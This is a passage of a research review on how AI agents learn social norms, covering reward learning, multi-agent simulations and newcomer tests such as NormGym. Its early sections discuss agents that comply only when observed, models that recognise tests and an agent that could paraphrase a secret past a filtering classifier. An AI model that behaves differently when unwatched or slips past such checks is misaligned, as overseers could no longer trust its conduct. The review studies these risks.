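The November paper adds cases in which training scores the outcome but misses the violation. A reviewer might see that the email agent closed the deal and overlook the private message it forwarded to do so. The agent that breaks the norm then gets more reward than the honest one, whose deal stays stalled. Baum and colleagues use the term "goal pressure" for the strength of the reward for finishing tasks, and argue that this pressure makes training favour an agent that follows the norm only when a violation would be caught.

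The natural response is to detect violations better. A sensor on each bedroom door could record every time the robot entered without knocking, so for that norm the third premise might be false. But a sensor would be much less useful for detecting a condescending tone or a tactless question. Random checks can also help if the agent can't predict them, because it then has to treat every violation as risky. Baum and colleagues accept this, but note that random checks only restore an average penalty, which a large enough gain can still outweigh. Agents may also get better at recognising checks.

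### What a trained agent may learn anyway

A reward specifies what training encourages, but a neural network may learn something broader. A robot that has knocked at thousands of doors may have learned to knock even when nobody is watching, because always knocking is a simpler policy than first estimating whether anyone would notice. Baum and colleagues agree that something like a real prohibition could develop inside a network. But a language model may already be able to recognise when it is being tested, which makes it easier to learn to follow a norm only when observed.

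They argue that goal pressure favours the selective policy because it earns more reward, but that this does not determine the size of the effect. The size depends on how strongly training rewards success and how often success requires an unnoticed violation. If success almost never requires one, the tendency towards simplicity might well outweigh goal pressure. The claim that training "selects for" selective compliance is therefore more convincing for agents trained on long, difficult tasks than for a robot that can almost always deliver water politely.

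The argument also applies less clearly to learners that treat feedback as information, such as Ho and colleagues' message-reading programs. A care robot of this kind could keep knocking while the nurse is away. As Baum and colleagues' argument implies, the nurse's feedback would also fit the rule "knock only when the nurse is watching". But a robot that initially gave this rule a low probability would still learn to knock whether or not the nurse was watching. That initial probability would have to come from its designer or from earlier learning.

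Developers also train models directly on examples and on documents that explain norms, without rewards or penalties. Baum and colleagues concede that their argument about prices does not apply to such training. They report that after a developer used constitution-based documents and stories about ethical AI, its later models showed none of the misconduct that an earlier model had shown in a particular test. They object that these examples, like rewards, leave open how a model behaves when nobody would notice. This objection is weaker than their objection to rewards, because it gives no reason to expect the model to behave badly.

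Baum and colleagues argue that even when a model reads a written rule before it acts, training has shaped how it responds to rules. The model may treat the rule as binding, or it may follow the rule only where doing so has earned rewards, and its behaviour looks the same either way whenever someone is checking. This is a reason for doubt about how the model behaves when unobserved, but it doesn't show that the model treats the rule as a price.

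Evidence from existing models is mixed. Some have behaved worse when they believed nobody would notice or act on what they did. But Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), cited by Baum and colleagues, compared 25 models and found that only five complied differently depending on the conditions they were told about. Further training reduced the difference in some models and increased it in others. Recognising a test rarely changed what models did, and when it did, the effect went in either direction.

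Baum and colleagues limit their claim to what training encodes and favours. They do not predict the same behaviour in every model, or say that every trained model complies selectively or has hidden goals of its own. This caution makes the claim hard to refute. If a model misbehaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched, that supports the claim, but if it behaves well, they can say that it may have detected the test. They do make one prediction that researchers can check across many models: as agents become more capable, their violations should depend more on whether anyone would notice, instead of simply becoming rarer.

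### Making some violations impossible

Baum and colleagues apply their proposal only to a "prohibitive core" of norms, such as keeping confidences, staying within granted permissions and not deleting data without the required approval. They don't try to settle which norms belong in this core. For speed limits, they think a penalty that other rewards can outweigh may be enough, because society accepts that drivers will sometimes trade a little safety for time. Many rules of etiquette seem closer to speed limits than to confidentiality, since few people would want a care robot to be physically incapable of interrupting a conversation.

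They want a fixed layer of software between the agent and the world to enforce the core norms. If this layer denies the agent access to a file, the agent cannot read it. The email agent could write ordinary letters freely, but a person would have to check any message to someone outside an approved list before it was sent. These limits would hold whether or not the agent thought anyone was watching. Developers could also test the layer more reliably than they could test the agent, because the layer doesn't behave differently when tested.

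One objection is that people trust colleagues without knowing what they do in private. Baum et al. reply that a colleague can face consequences later, whereas a trained policy has no lasting interests that punishment could affect. They also judge that current methods cannot reliably read an agent's real dispositions from its internal workings, partly because researchers often validate these methods against observed behaviour.

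The software layer has its own weaknesses. A program can check a message's address, but the agent could paraphrase a secret and send it to an approved recipient. Detecting the paraphrase takes a learned classifier, which can make mistakes that the agent has an incentive to find. Baum and colleagues accept that complete protection is not yet possible in such cases. They also leave out norms that require case-by-case judgement, such as those against misleading framing, and recommend continued human oversight for these norms.

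For a care robot, the equivalent might be a bedroom door that unlocks only when the resident answers or an emergency alarm sounds. This would stop the robot from walking in, but no lock could make it wait a polite length of time before knocking again or use the right greeting. The designer would also need to know the norm already, so the lock can't help a robot discover what a new community expects.

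A less drastic measure is to reduce goal pressure by giving agents credit for stopping when they cannot finish a task properly. Suppose the care robot gets 3 points more for walking in than for leaving with the water undelivered, and the average penalty for walking in is 2 points. If it got 2 points for reporting that nobody answered and coming back later, walking in would gain it only 1 point more, which is less than the penalty, so it would wait. Baum and colleagues recommend giving agents in general an option like this, but warn that it makes violations rarer without ruling them out. If the resident never complained, the average penalty would be zero, and the robot would walk in for the 1 extra point.

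## Norms learned from reward in simulated groups

Neufeld and colleagues wrote the norms that their Pac-Man agents had to follow, and a program imposed every penalty. In other experiments, agents in a simulated group penalise one another. These experiments are the best evidence that reward-driven agents can acquire norms, and in one of them the agents settled on norms that nobody had written. How far the results apply to a care robot depends on what the researchers built into each simulation.

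### The poisonous berry

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies groups of agents that gather berries in a small two-dimensional world. A fuller analysis appeared in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents from a population of 12 play at a time. Each has its own neural network, starts by acting at random and sees only the pixels around it.

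Berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. The pink ones are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act. After that, an agent that ate a pink berry gets only 1 point for each further berry.

The agents can also zap each other with a beam. Normally, the agent that fires loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In two of the three versions of this world, some berries are taboo, and an agent that eats one changes colour. Only the other agents can see this mark, which stays until one of them zaps the offender. An agent that zaps a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20.

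In the version without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. By the time the poison acted, they had eaten many other berries, so they couldn't work out which one had poisoned them. When pink berries were taboo, a zap could follow soon after an agent ate one, and the agents learned to leave them alone. Their groups then got more total reward than groups without a taboo, even after all losses from punishment were deducted. The agents learned to comply with this norm by trial and error in the strict sense.

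The agents learned in a fixed order. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, since doing so only lost them points. They then got better at zapping marked ones, and only later ate fewer taboo berries. The rewards help explain why compliance came last. An agent standing next to a taboo berry gains 4 points by eating it and loses 35 if another agent zaps it. Ignoring the poison, eating the berry raises the agent's expected score unless the chance of being zapped is above 4/35, or about 11%. Breaking the taboo may well have been the better choice while agents were still bad at zapping marked ones.

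### Why a pointless rule helped

The third version had a taboo on pink berries and a silly rule, which was a taboo on berries of one harmless colour. Yet groups with both taboos learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly than groups with only the useful one. Köster and colleagues also divided training into ten periods and compared the total earnings of 15 groups of each kind. The groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for making ten comparisons.

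The silly rule helped agents learn to enforce the useful taboo because punishing takes the same skill whatever the offence. An agent has to spot the marked offender, chase it and aim the beam. To comply, however, it must learn to recognise each forbidden colour separately. If all 24 colours were equally common and agents ate at random, one taboo would mark an agent after every 24th berry on average and two taboos after every 12th, so the silly rule would give punishers about twice as much practice. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although their world contained twice as many.

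Two further results support this explanation. Among groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). In the silly-rule groups, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could be due to chance. The researchers also put single agents in a room with only a berry or a marked agent. Agents from the silly-rule groups were slower to approach the pink berry and quicker to zap the marked agent.

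The benefit to total earnings did not last. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, so a pointless taboo reduces earnings for as long as agents keep breaking it. The benefit also varied with the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison acted. It tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, but Köster and colleagues found no steady trend. The silly rule did seem to make enforcement more stable. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to zapping unmarked agents, but no group with both taboos did.

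In this account, the silly rule mainly trains the enforcers. If a nursing home required a particular greeting, residents would get more practice at correcting the care robot, and they might then object more promptly when it failed to knock. But the robot would learn nothing about knocking from being corrected about greetings.

The simulation also fixed which berries were taboo, marked every offender and gave punishers 15 points, nearly as much as four berries. A nursing-home robot under the same rules would glow red after failing to knock, visibly to everyone but itself, until someone was rewarded for scolding it. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they provided this "hefty reward" and have not shown that punishment would arise without it.

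### Norms that nobody wrote

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn what their group disapproved of from the zaps they used to punish each other. The researchers did not decide in advance which behaviour was wrong, and the group's norms were still forming as the agents learned them.

All sanctions are public in these simulations. Whenever one agent is in a position to zap another, every agent in the group finds out what the first agent saw and whether it fired. From these records, each agent trains a classifier, Ψ, which estimates the probability that the group would punish what is happening in a given scene. Training adjusts the classifier to make this loss as small as possible:

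L = −(1/M) × Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

The sum runs over the M occasions on which an agent could have zapped another. For each occasion, c is what the agent saw, and z is 1 if it zapped and 0 if it didn't. The loss is large when the classifier gave a high probability to the wrong outcome. If it put the probability of a zap at 90%, the occasion adds 0.1 to the sum if the agent zapped and 2.3 if it didn't.

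The agent then receives a bonus, Ω, on top of its ordinary reward:

- Ω = +α if it zaps another agent and Ψ is at least 0.5
- Ω = −β if it zaps another agent and Ψ is below 0.5
- Ω = 0 if it doesn't zap

An agent earns reward for punishing what the group would punish and loses reward for punishing anything else. In the first of the two simulations, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, while a berry was worth 1 or 2 points. The agents got no bonus for complying, but they had a reason to avoid punishment. A zap froze an agent for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards cost it 10 points and removed it from the game for a while.

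That simulation, called Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and berries of three colours. Agents can replant a berry patch in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 points for a green one. By the growth rule, a field of one colour yields about three times as many berries as an equal mix. If everyone eats an equal share of what grows, the choices compare as follows, counting the mixed field's yield as 1:

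| Field | Berries | Value to an agent that prefers red | Value to an agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |

So the group benefits from agreeing on a colour, but its members disagree about which one, and each would rather eat than plant. The second simulation, Clean Up with Startup Problem, is similar. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent would rather eat while others clean.

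Vinitsky and colleagues ran the first simulation 20 times and the second 10 times. In both, groups with the classifier and bonus earned more on average than groups that used the same learning algorithm without them. In the berry world, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the field on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry world and rose in the other, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped.

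Some groups settled on planting blue, even though an all-blue field is worse than an all-red one for half the agents and better for none. If agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to approve of planting blue, and the bonus reinforced the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that human norms can be just as arbitrary, and that in some games their agents might arrive only at harmful or unfair norms. A robot with this design would learn whatever norms its community enforces. If the staff of a nursing home snapped at anyone who spent time chatting with residents, the robot would learn to disapprove of chatting.

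### How much the classifier needed

Groups in which each agent's classifier learned only from the sanctions it had observed itself still did better than groups without a classifier, but not as well as groups with public sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the agents had too few examples. With public sanctions, 16 agents can produce up to 1,600 examples every 100 steps. A robot in a nursing home where people behave well would also see very few sanctions.

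The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a set time. When they kept training it in the second simulation, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They are not certain why. One possibility is that once agents stopped breaking the norm, the classifier received no new examples of violations and lost the ability to recognise them. Another is that agents kept zapping cooperative neighbours during random exploration, and the classifier learned to recommend this. Freezing the classifier works if the norm never changes, but a care robot with a frozen classifier would keep enforcing old rules after the home had adopted new ones.

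Finally, the classifier works from a single image, so it can only learn norms whose violations are visible. The simulations make them visible by giving each agent the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and turning agents grey when they have been eating. In an early version of the berry world, agents with little left to replant still turned grey when they ate, which made them look like shirkers. They learned to avoid this by rapidly recolouring berries, until the researchers changed the rule.

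These results count against the claim in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such agents cannot recognise existing norms, because the classifier soon predicted accurately which behaviour others would punish. It did so even though zaps were somewhat ambiguous, since agents also zapped each other to get at food. But the classifier learns from sanctions against every agent in the group, which goes beyond strict trial and error. The agents also all learned together from the start, which is easier than joining a group with settled rules.

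Because residents already care about their norms, a care robot trained by reward would arguably not need a bonus for punishing others. It would only have to learn to comply, as Köster and colleagues' agents did from their own penalties. However, those agents learned to comply only after their neighbours had become good at punishing, so residents would have to correct the robot just as reliably. The agents' training also ran for about a billion steps.

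Researchers have also used RL to choose norms for a group. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (2026), Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos trained an agent to pick which of 16 rules a simulated population should use to judge reputations, and rewarded the agent when the population cooperated. The agent does not have to follow any of these rules itself.

### Language-model agents that report each other

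Agents based on language models don't have to discover a norm from zaps if their prompt states it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied whether such agents could enforce stated norms on each other by reporting violations. The agents competed to market products on social media, to provide the most popular chatbot or to catch fish from a shared lake. In the simplest system, any report immediately removed the accused agent from the competition.

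Half the agents in each group were bad actors. In one set of experiments, the researchers had fine-tuned them on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the competitions. These agents broke the norms more often and filed false reports against rivals. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as violators. In the fishery, the bad actors' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone, including the agent that reports it.

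Checking each report before acting on it and tracking each reporter's reliability both helped, although no system was best in every setting. Without such checks, reports are poor evidence of what a community forbids, and a classifier like Vinitsky and colleagues' that learned from them would partly learn which competitors the agents wanted to get rid of. Removing an offender protects the group but, unlike a zap, gives the offender no further chance to behave better.

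### The agent that carried on

An offender that stays in the group may not improve either. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents that used the same Grok language model but had different character profiles. The agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In one of the studies, any victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

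Over ten runs of two simulated days each, one agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Each agent acted once per simulated hour, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour, so sanctioned agents typically reoffended at about their next opportunity. Of the eight sanctions with no later crime by the same agent, seven came in the last two hours of a run, when there was hardly time for another. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

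Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict instead of as a penalty. It could read that it had lost something, but its instructions gave it no reason to avoid the loss. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a sanction that leaves the prompt unchanged may have no effect on such an agent. Nothing in the town retrained the language model after a sanction, whereas in the berry world a zap enters the reward, and training then changes the network that chose the offence.

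The sanctions may also have been too small. An agent gained 80 points of Influence, which determined its pay, from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. But victims and witnesses reported only about one crime in three, so the average loss was about 69 points even when every valid report led to a sanction, and a perfectly calculating agent would also have continued. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because switching off the effects of Influence in an earlier study did not clearly reduce crime. Anchor seems to have responded more to its profile than to gains or losses.

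The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when reports depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record made proof certain. They received only three sanctions in total, so they can hardly have learned much from punishment. In the second condition, their prompts also stated that a reported crime would always be proven, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues cannot separate the statement's effect from that of the proof itself. If the statement caused the drop, the agents were responding to an instruction.

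The study used one model and five short runs per condition, and it tested a record-keeping system that its own researchers had helped to design. Because one agent in the town was instructed to cause conflict, the results are also weak evidence of how an ordinary language-model agent would react to punishment. The study does show that even frequent, well-proven sanctions can fail if nothing in the agent turns them into a reason to change. A care robot based on a language model might understand a resident's complaint perfectly and apologise for walking in. If its instructions put speed first, it would still walk in the next evening unless it remembered the complaint and gave it enough weight, or its developers used the complaint to train it.

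## Tests of newcomers who must learn an unfamiliar rule

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents formed their norms together, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents could read theirs in a prompt. A care robot, by contrast, would join a nursing home whose rules were already settled but not all written down. In 2026, several research groups tested AI agents in this situation by placing them in an established group without telling them its rule.

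### Why the rules are arbitrary

If a language model knocks at a resident's door in a test, it may have learned to do so from the residents' reactions or from its training data. Its behaviour is the same either way, so to measure learning, researchers need a rule that the model can't already know. Silly rules, such as walking around a café only on even-numbered turns, work well because they don't appear in etiquette guides.

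This makes the tests harder than ordinary life in one respect. Most of a nursing home's norms are familiar, and a robot that already knew them would have much less to learn. A low score on silly rules is therefore more informative about how a robot would handle the rules peculiar to one home, and doesn't mean that it would enter bedrooms uninvited.

### Fifty hidden norms

NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues, takes place on a grid that represents a café, a library or one of eight other places. A newcomer shares it with five to nine other agents, who wear orange, green or blue shirts. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait. One of 50 norms applies in each community:

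- 12 access norms restrict where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave through the left door.
- 11 procedure norms restrict how or when an agent moves, such as only clockwise around the edge of the room.
- 16 coordination norms set the shape of the queue, which might have to zigzag away from the counter.
- 11 allocation norms decide who gets what. In one, each shirt colour has its own exit.

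Nothing physically stops an agent from breaking the norm. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each violation.

A language-model newcomer has 200 steps in the café to work out the norm. Most of the other agents comply, but at least one doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent receive red crosses. After every step, the newcomer writes down what it believes the norm is. The researchers then freeze this belief and test the newcomer three times in the café and three times in a place it hasn't seen.

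Their main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to reach both goals without ever breaking the norm. They set up every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A planning program that ignored norms completed every task but had a joint success rate of 0%.

### Trial-and-error agents that learned to wait

For the trial-and-error agents, Li and colleagues used deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn by the same kind of update as the care robot at the door but store the values in a neural network. They trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as a language model got. They also compared a simple network with a convolutional one (CNN), a design suited to reading maps. In the café, the results were:

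| Reward during training | Simple network: task success | Simple network: joint success | CNN: task success | CNN: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties for violations or collisions | 100.0% | 6.7% | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Both penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Both penalties, plus points for approaching the goal | 39.0% | 8.7% | 54.7% | 7.3% |

(Task success gives half credit for reaching one goal.)

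Without penalties, the agents learned the task almost perfectly but broke the norm nearly every time. With penalties, the number of test episodes in which they both completed the task and followed the norm rose from 10 to 12 out of 150 for the simple network and from 13 to 19 for the CNN, but overall task success fell sharply.

Every violation brought a penalty at the same step, so delay can't explain this failure. It was also clear which move had caused the penalty. The agent only had to work out what was wrong with that move, which might be the square, the direction, the turn or the other agents nearby.

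One likely reason is that the penalties discouraged the agents from acting. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents were avoiding penalties, and the size of the rewards makes this plausible. If agents may move only on even turns, for example, an agent that picks its actions at random moves on four steps in five, and half of those moves fall on odd turns. It loses an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points per step to penalties, whereas an agent that waits loses 0.1 points per step.

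Waiting is a poor choice in the long run. An agent that waits through a 100-step episode loses 10 points, while one that reached both goals in 30 steps would finish with 17 points if it followed the norm and −3 if it broke it once. But an agent has to reach a goal to discover this, and it rarely reaches one after it has learned to stand still.

The extra points for approaching the goal got the agents moving again but did not consistently improve joint success. Inaction was only part of the problem, because many agents that finished the task still broke the norm. The extra points may also have drawn agents towards the shortest route, which was often forbidden.

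With both penalties, the CNN reached 44.4% joint success on access norms, 9.1% on allocation norms and zero on the other two families. Access norms are probably the easiest to learn from penalties because a forbidden door is forbidden at every step. The network could not learn some procedure norms because it lacked the necessary memory. One of them lets an agent sit down only after it has visited a marked zone, but the network's input recorded only the agent's latest move. The lack of memory can't explain the failures on queues, where the agent could see everyone's position.

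In unfamiliar places, joint success was 2.0% for both networks. This result is less informative about norms, because even the agents trained without penalties had mostly learned their way around one café and completed the task only 24% and 34% of the time in unfamiliar places.

Köster and colleagues' agents did learn a taboo from penalties, but they trained for about a billion steps, a thousand times as many as Li and colleagues' agents. Li and colleagues also used DQN, a fairly basic method, and trained each network only once per norm. Their result shows that immediate and reliable penalties are not enough for a standard RL agent with a million steps of practice, though a better algorithm or more training might succeed. But a million steps is already a lot for a care robot. At one step per second, it would have to practise with residents for more than eleven days without a break.

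### Language models in the same café

The strongest language models did much better with far less experience:

| Newcomer | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

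Ministral-3-8B was the best of four small open models, two of which never succeeded in the café. The large models' performance dropped fairly little in new places, so what they had learned did not depend on the café's floor plan.

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success more than doubled. It could evidently follow most of the norms, and its main difficulty was finding out what they were.

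The human score of 88.0% doesn't show that an ordinary person beats Opus 5, because Li and colleagues counted only the best human performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, an average of four attempts per norm. If every attempt simply passed or failed with the same probability, a 41% success rate would be enough for the best of four attempts to pass 88% of the time. Li and colleagues present the human score mainly as evidence that people can solve the tasks, and it does support that conclusion.

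### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked how the models' written beliefs changed. Another language model rated how close each belief was to the true norm, and people who checked 300 of these ratings agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

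Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised this belief only when it received a penalty itself. Most of the human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

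The models' memory may account for part of this. It listed the newcomer's own penalties, including up to five from before the last ten steps, but other agents' red crosses appeared only in the current picture. A model could keep track of those only by mentioning them in its notes. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because there were about three moves per step that contradicted GPT-5.6 Sol's theory, or about 30 in the last ten steps alone.

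This weakens one premise of the argument against relying on trial and error alone: that demonstrations supply what rewards leave out. These models saw plenty of compliant behaviour but learned little from it. They learned mostly from the same kind of evidence as a trial-and-error learner, although they needed far less of it.

The models also tended to infer too many rules. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described how to join the line and move forward, but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

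### Training a model to find norms

Li and colleagues next tried to teach the general skill of finding norms. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small language model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They used RL with rewards from programs that had access to the norm, so the model was not learning only from the community's sanctions. Different versions of the training rewarded the model for picking the norm from a list, choosing a good move that followed the norm, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, or both moving and judging.

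Before training, the model had a joint success rate of 0% on the held-out norms. Training on both moving and judging raised it to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes, and no other version got above 3.9%. The model did improve at the exercises themselves. After training on judgement alone, for example, it judged 80% of moves correctly under unfamiliar norms, up from 53%. But this version never succeeded when it had to gather the evidence and act on it. In all versions, the model's beliefs still hardly changed after it watched other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

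### A debate with a secret rule

Wynn and colleagues used a sanction that is harder to interpret than a red cross. Their newcomer, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, discusses difficult multiple-choice questions with two established members of a community. The members follow one of 48 silly norms, such as including a check mark, beginning each message with the made-up word "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the members share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer gets this reply promptly but can't tell from it which part of the message was wrong, or even that the message broke a rule.

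The newcomer works through 50 questions, at first mostly watching the members and later mostly taking part. With only a memory of its last ten discussions, it rarely followed the norm. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did little better under the same conditions.

Wynn and colleagues then added a norm module, in which a language model studies past discussions and edits the newcomer's messages before the members see them. One version states the norm and then applies it. Another compares the members' messages with those that received a refusal, and a third estimates what each member believes the norm to be. The version that did best on average followed the norm 61% of the time. It edits each message to resemble the members' conversations, without stating a rule.

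Performance depended heavily on the norm. Across all modules, messages followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61% of the time, but followed norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times only 17% of the time. One model using the simple editing module began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but complied less than 2% of the time when the required word was "zorbax", which is no harder to copy. Success with one arbitrary rule is therefore weak evidence that a model will learn another.

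These results seem to conflict with NormGym, where models learned almost nothing from watching others comply. Much of the difference probably comes from the types of norm. A member who has to include a check mark displays the rule in every message, whereas an agent that avoids the left door just uses another one, as it might have done anyway. Similarly, a care robot that copies the staff would learn a greeting more easily than a prohibition.

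### Copying habits along with the norm

Copying causes problems when people also do things that no norm requires. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, and found that the modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. For example, when the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol, one module inferred that every message needed the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Modules that accounted for refusals copied fewer habits but still copied some.

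Copying all four features is a reasonable strategy when copying has no downside. The newcomer always gets an answer, although it never learns which feature mattered. In this experiment, it could have ruled out a habit by noticing that only one of the two members had it. If both members had shared the habits, the newcomer would have had to go beyond watching and leave out one feature at a time to see whether the members stopped answering. That takes at most four messages, only one of which breaks the norm. Trial and error can therefore identify the required feature when observation cannot, and can do so in a few messages if the learner already has a short list of candidate features and the community reacts every time.

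Wynn and colleagues tested whether the models would copy less when copying had a drawback. They limited replies to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but they become more selective when copying has a drawback. The modules mostly did not become more selective, and the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell sharply. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the module models, both fell by more than half.

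Wynn and colleagues conclude that current language models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it a community enforces, but this may be too broad. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms where it had scored perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. It still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than Gemma 4 31B, had clearer sanctions to learn from, and had already mastered these norms without the distraction. Over-imitation may therefore be worst in weaker models, or where sanctions are vague.

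### Noticing that there is a rule

Some models may fail because they don't search for a norm. In the debate experiment, the newcomer's instructions were to restore dialogue if others wouldn't engage, with no mention of norms. The norm modules were designed to find or imitate a norm, which may account for part of their advantage over memory alone.

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, measured how much a hint helps. They wrote 38 group chats in which the members demonstrate a local norm two or three times, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word or responding to bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy. The model being tested then writes the next message. Nobody in the chats sanctions anyone. The researchers kept only chats in which a model that hadn't seen the demonstrations tended to break the norm.

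When asked only to write the next message, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8%. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a local pattern or norm, they followed it in 81.6% and 84.2%. GPT-5.5 improved only from 34.2% to 36.8%, and one other model got worse. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few chats. The judge was also a Gemini model, although a person who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with 85.

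So at least some models can learn a norm from two or three examples but often don't use the examples to guide their own behaviour. A care robot's developers could easily tell it to expect local rules, but that may not be enough to fix this. The instructions in NormGym already told the models to infer the norm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored only 24.0%.

A sanction can also alert a model that it has broken a rule, if the model recognises it as a sanction. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) put six models into simulated chats whose members reacted when a model broke a hidden norm. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down 84.3% of the time, for instance by apologising or changing its tone, and the weakest model did so 57.6% of the time. Across the models, the rate was 80.4% after direct criticism and 61.4% after mockery. A resident who sarcastically thanks the robot for knocking may therefore have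 less effect than one who complains directly.

Backing down doesn't prove that a model has learned the norm. Jacniacki and Bilski also found that the more often members had demonstrated a norm before Opus 4.7 first broke it, the less often the model broke it afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, but the four open models did not. Jacniacki and Bilski take the pattern as evidence of learning from others' behaviour. It could partly reflect how easy each norm was, because a model tends to go longer before breaking an easy norm, so it sees more demonstrations first, and it also breaks that norm less often later.

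### Newer models

The NormGym scores may already be out of date. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and there appear to be no published NormGym results for their successors. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 give some indication of how much has changed. In this test, players must discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. According to the test's official leaderboard, ARC Prize's *Results*, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7% and GPT-6.2 had scored 100%.

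If this ability carries over to social rules, the newest models should do far better in NormGym. But a game's rules determine what is possible, so a player that misunderstands them usually finds that its plan doesn't work, whereas an agent in a community can break a norm and still reach its goal. The games also lack other people whose habits could mislead the player. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cautions that the games, with their deterministic rules and fixed goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world.

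In the same report, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had selected, but up to 99.9% with a system that preserved its reasoning between moves. NormGym's models had a record of their last ten steps, a few older penalties and one written belief. Some of their failures may therefore have come from forgetting evidence, and better memory might raise their scores without changing the models.

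## Whether people learn norms by trial and error

One objection is that people have reward systems in their brains and learn norms, so learning from reward must be enough to learn them. If that is right, the networks that stood still in NormGym's café were just poor reward learners, and a better one would learn norms, as children do.

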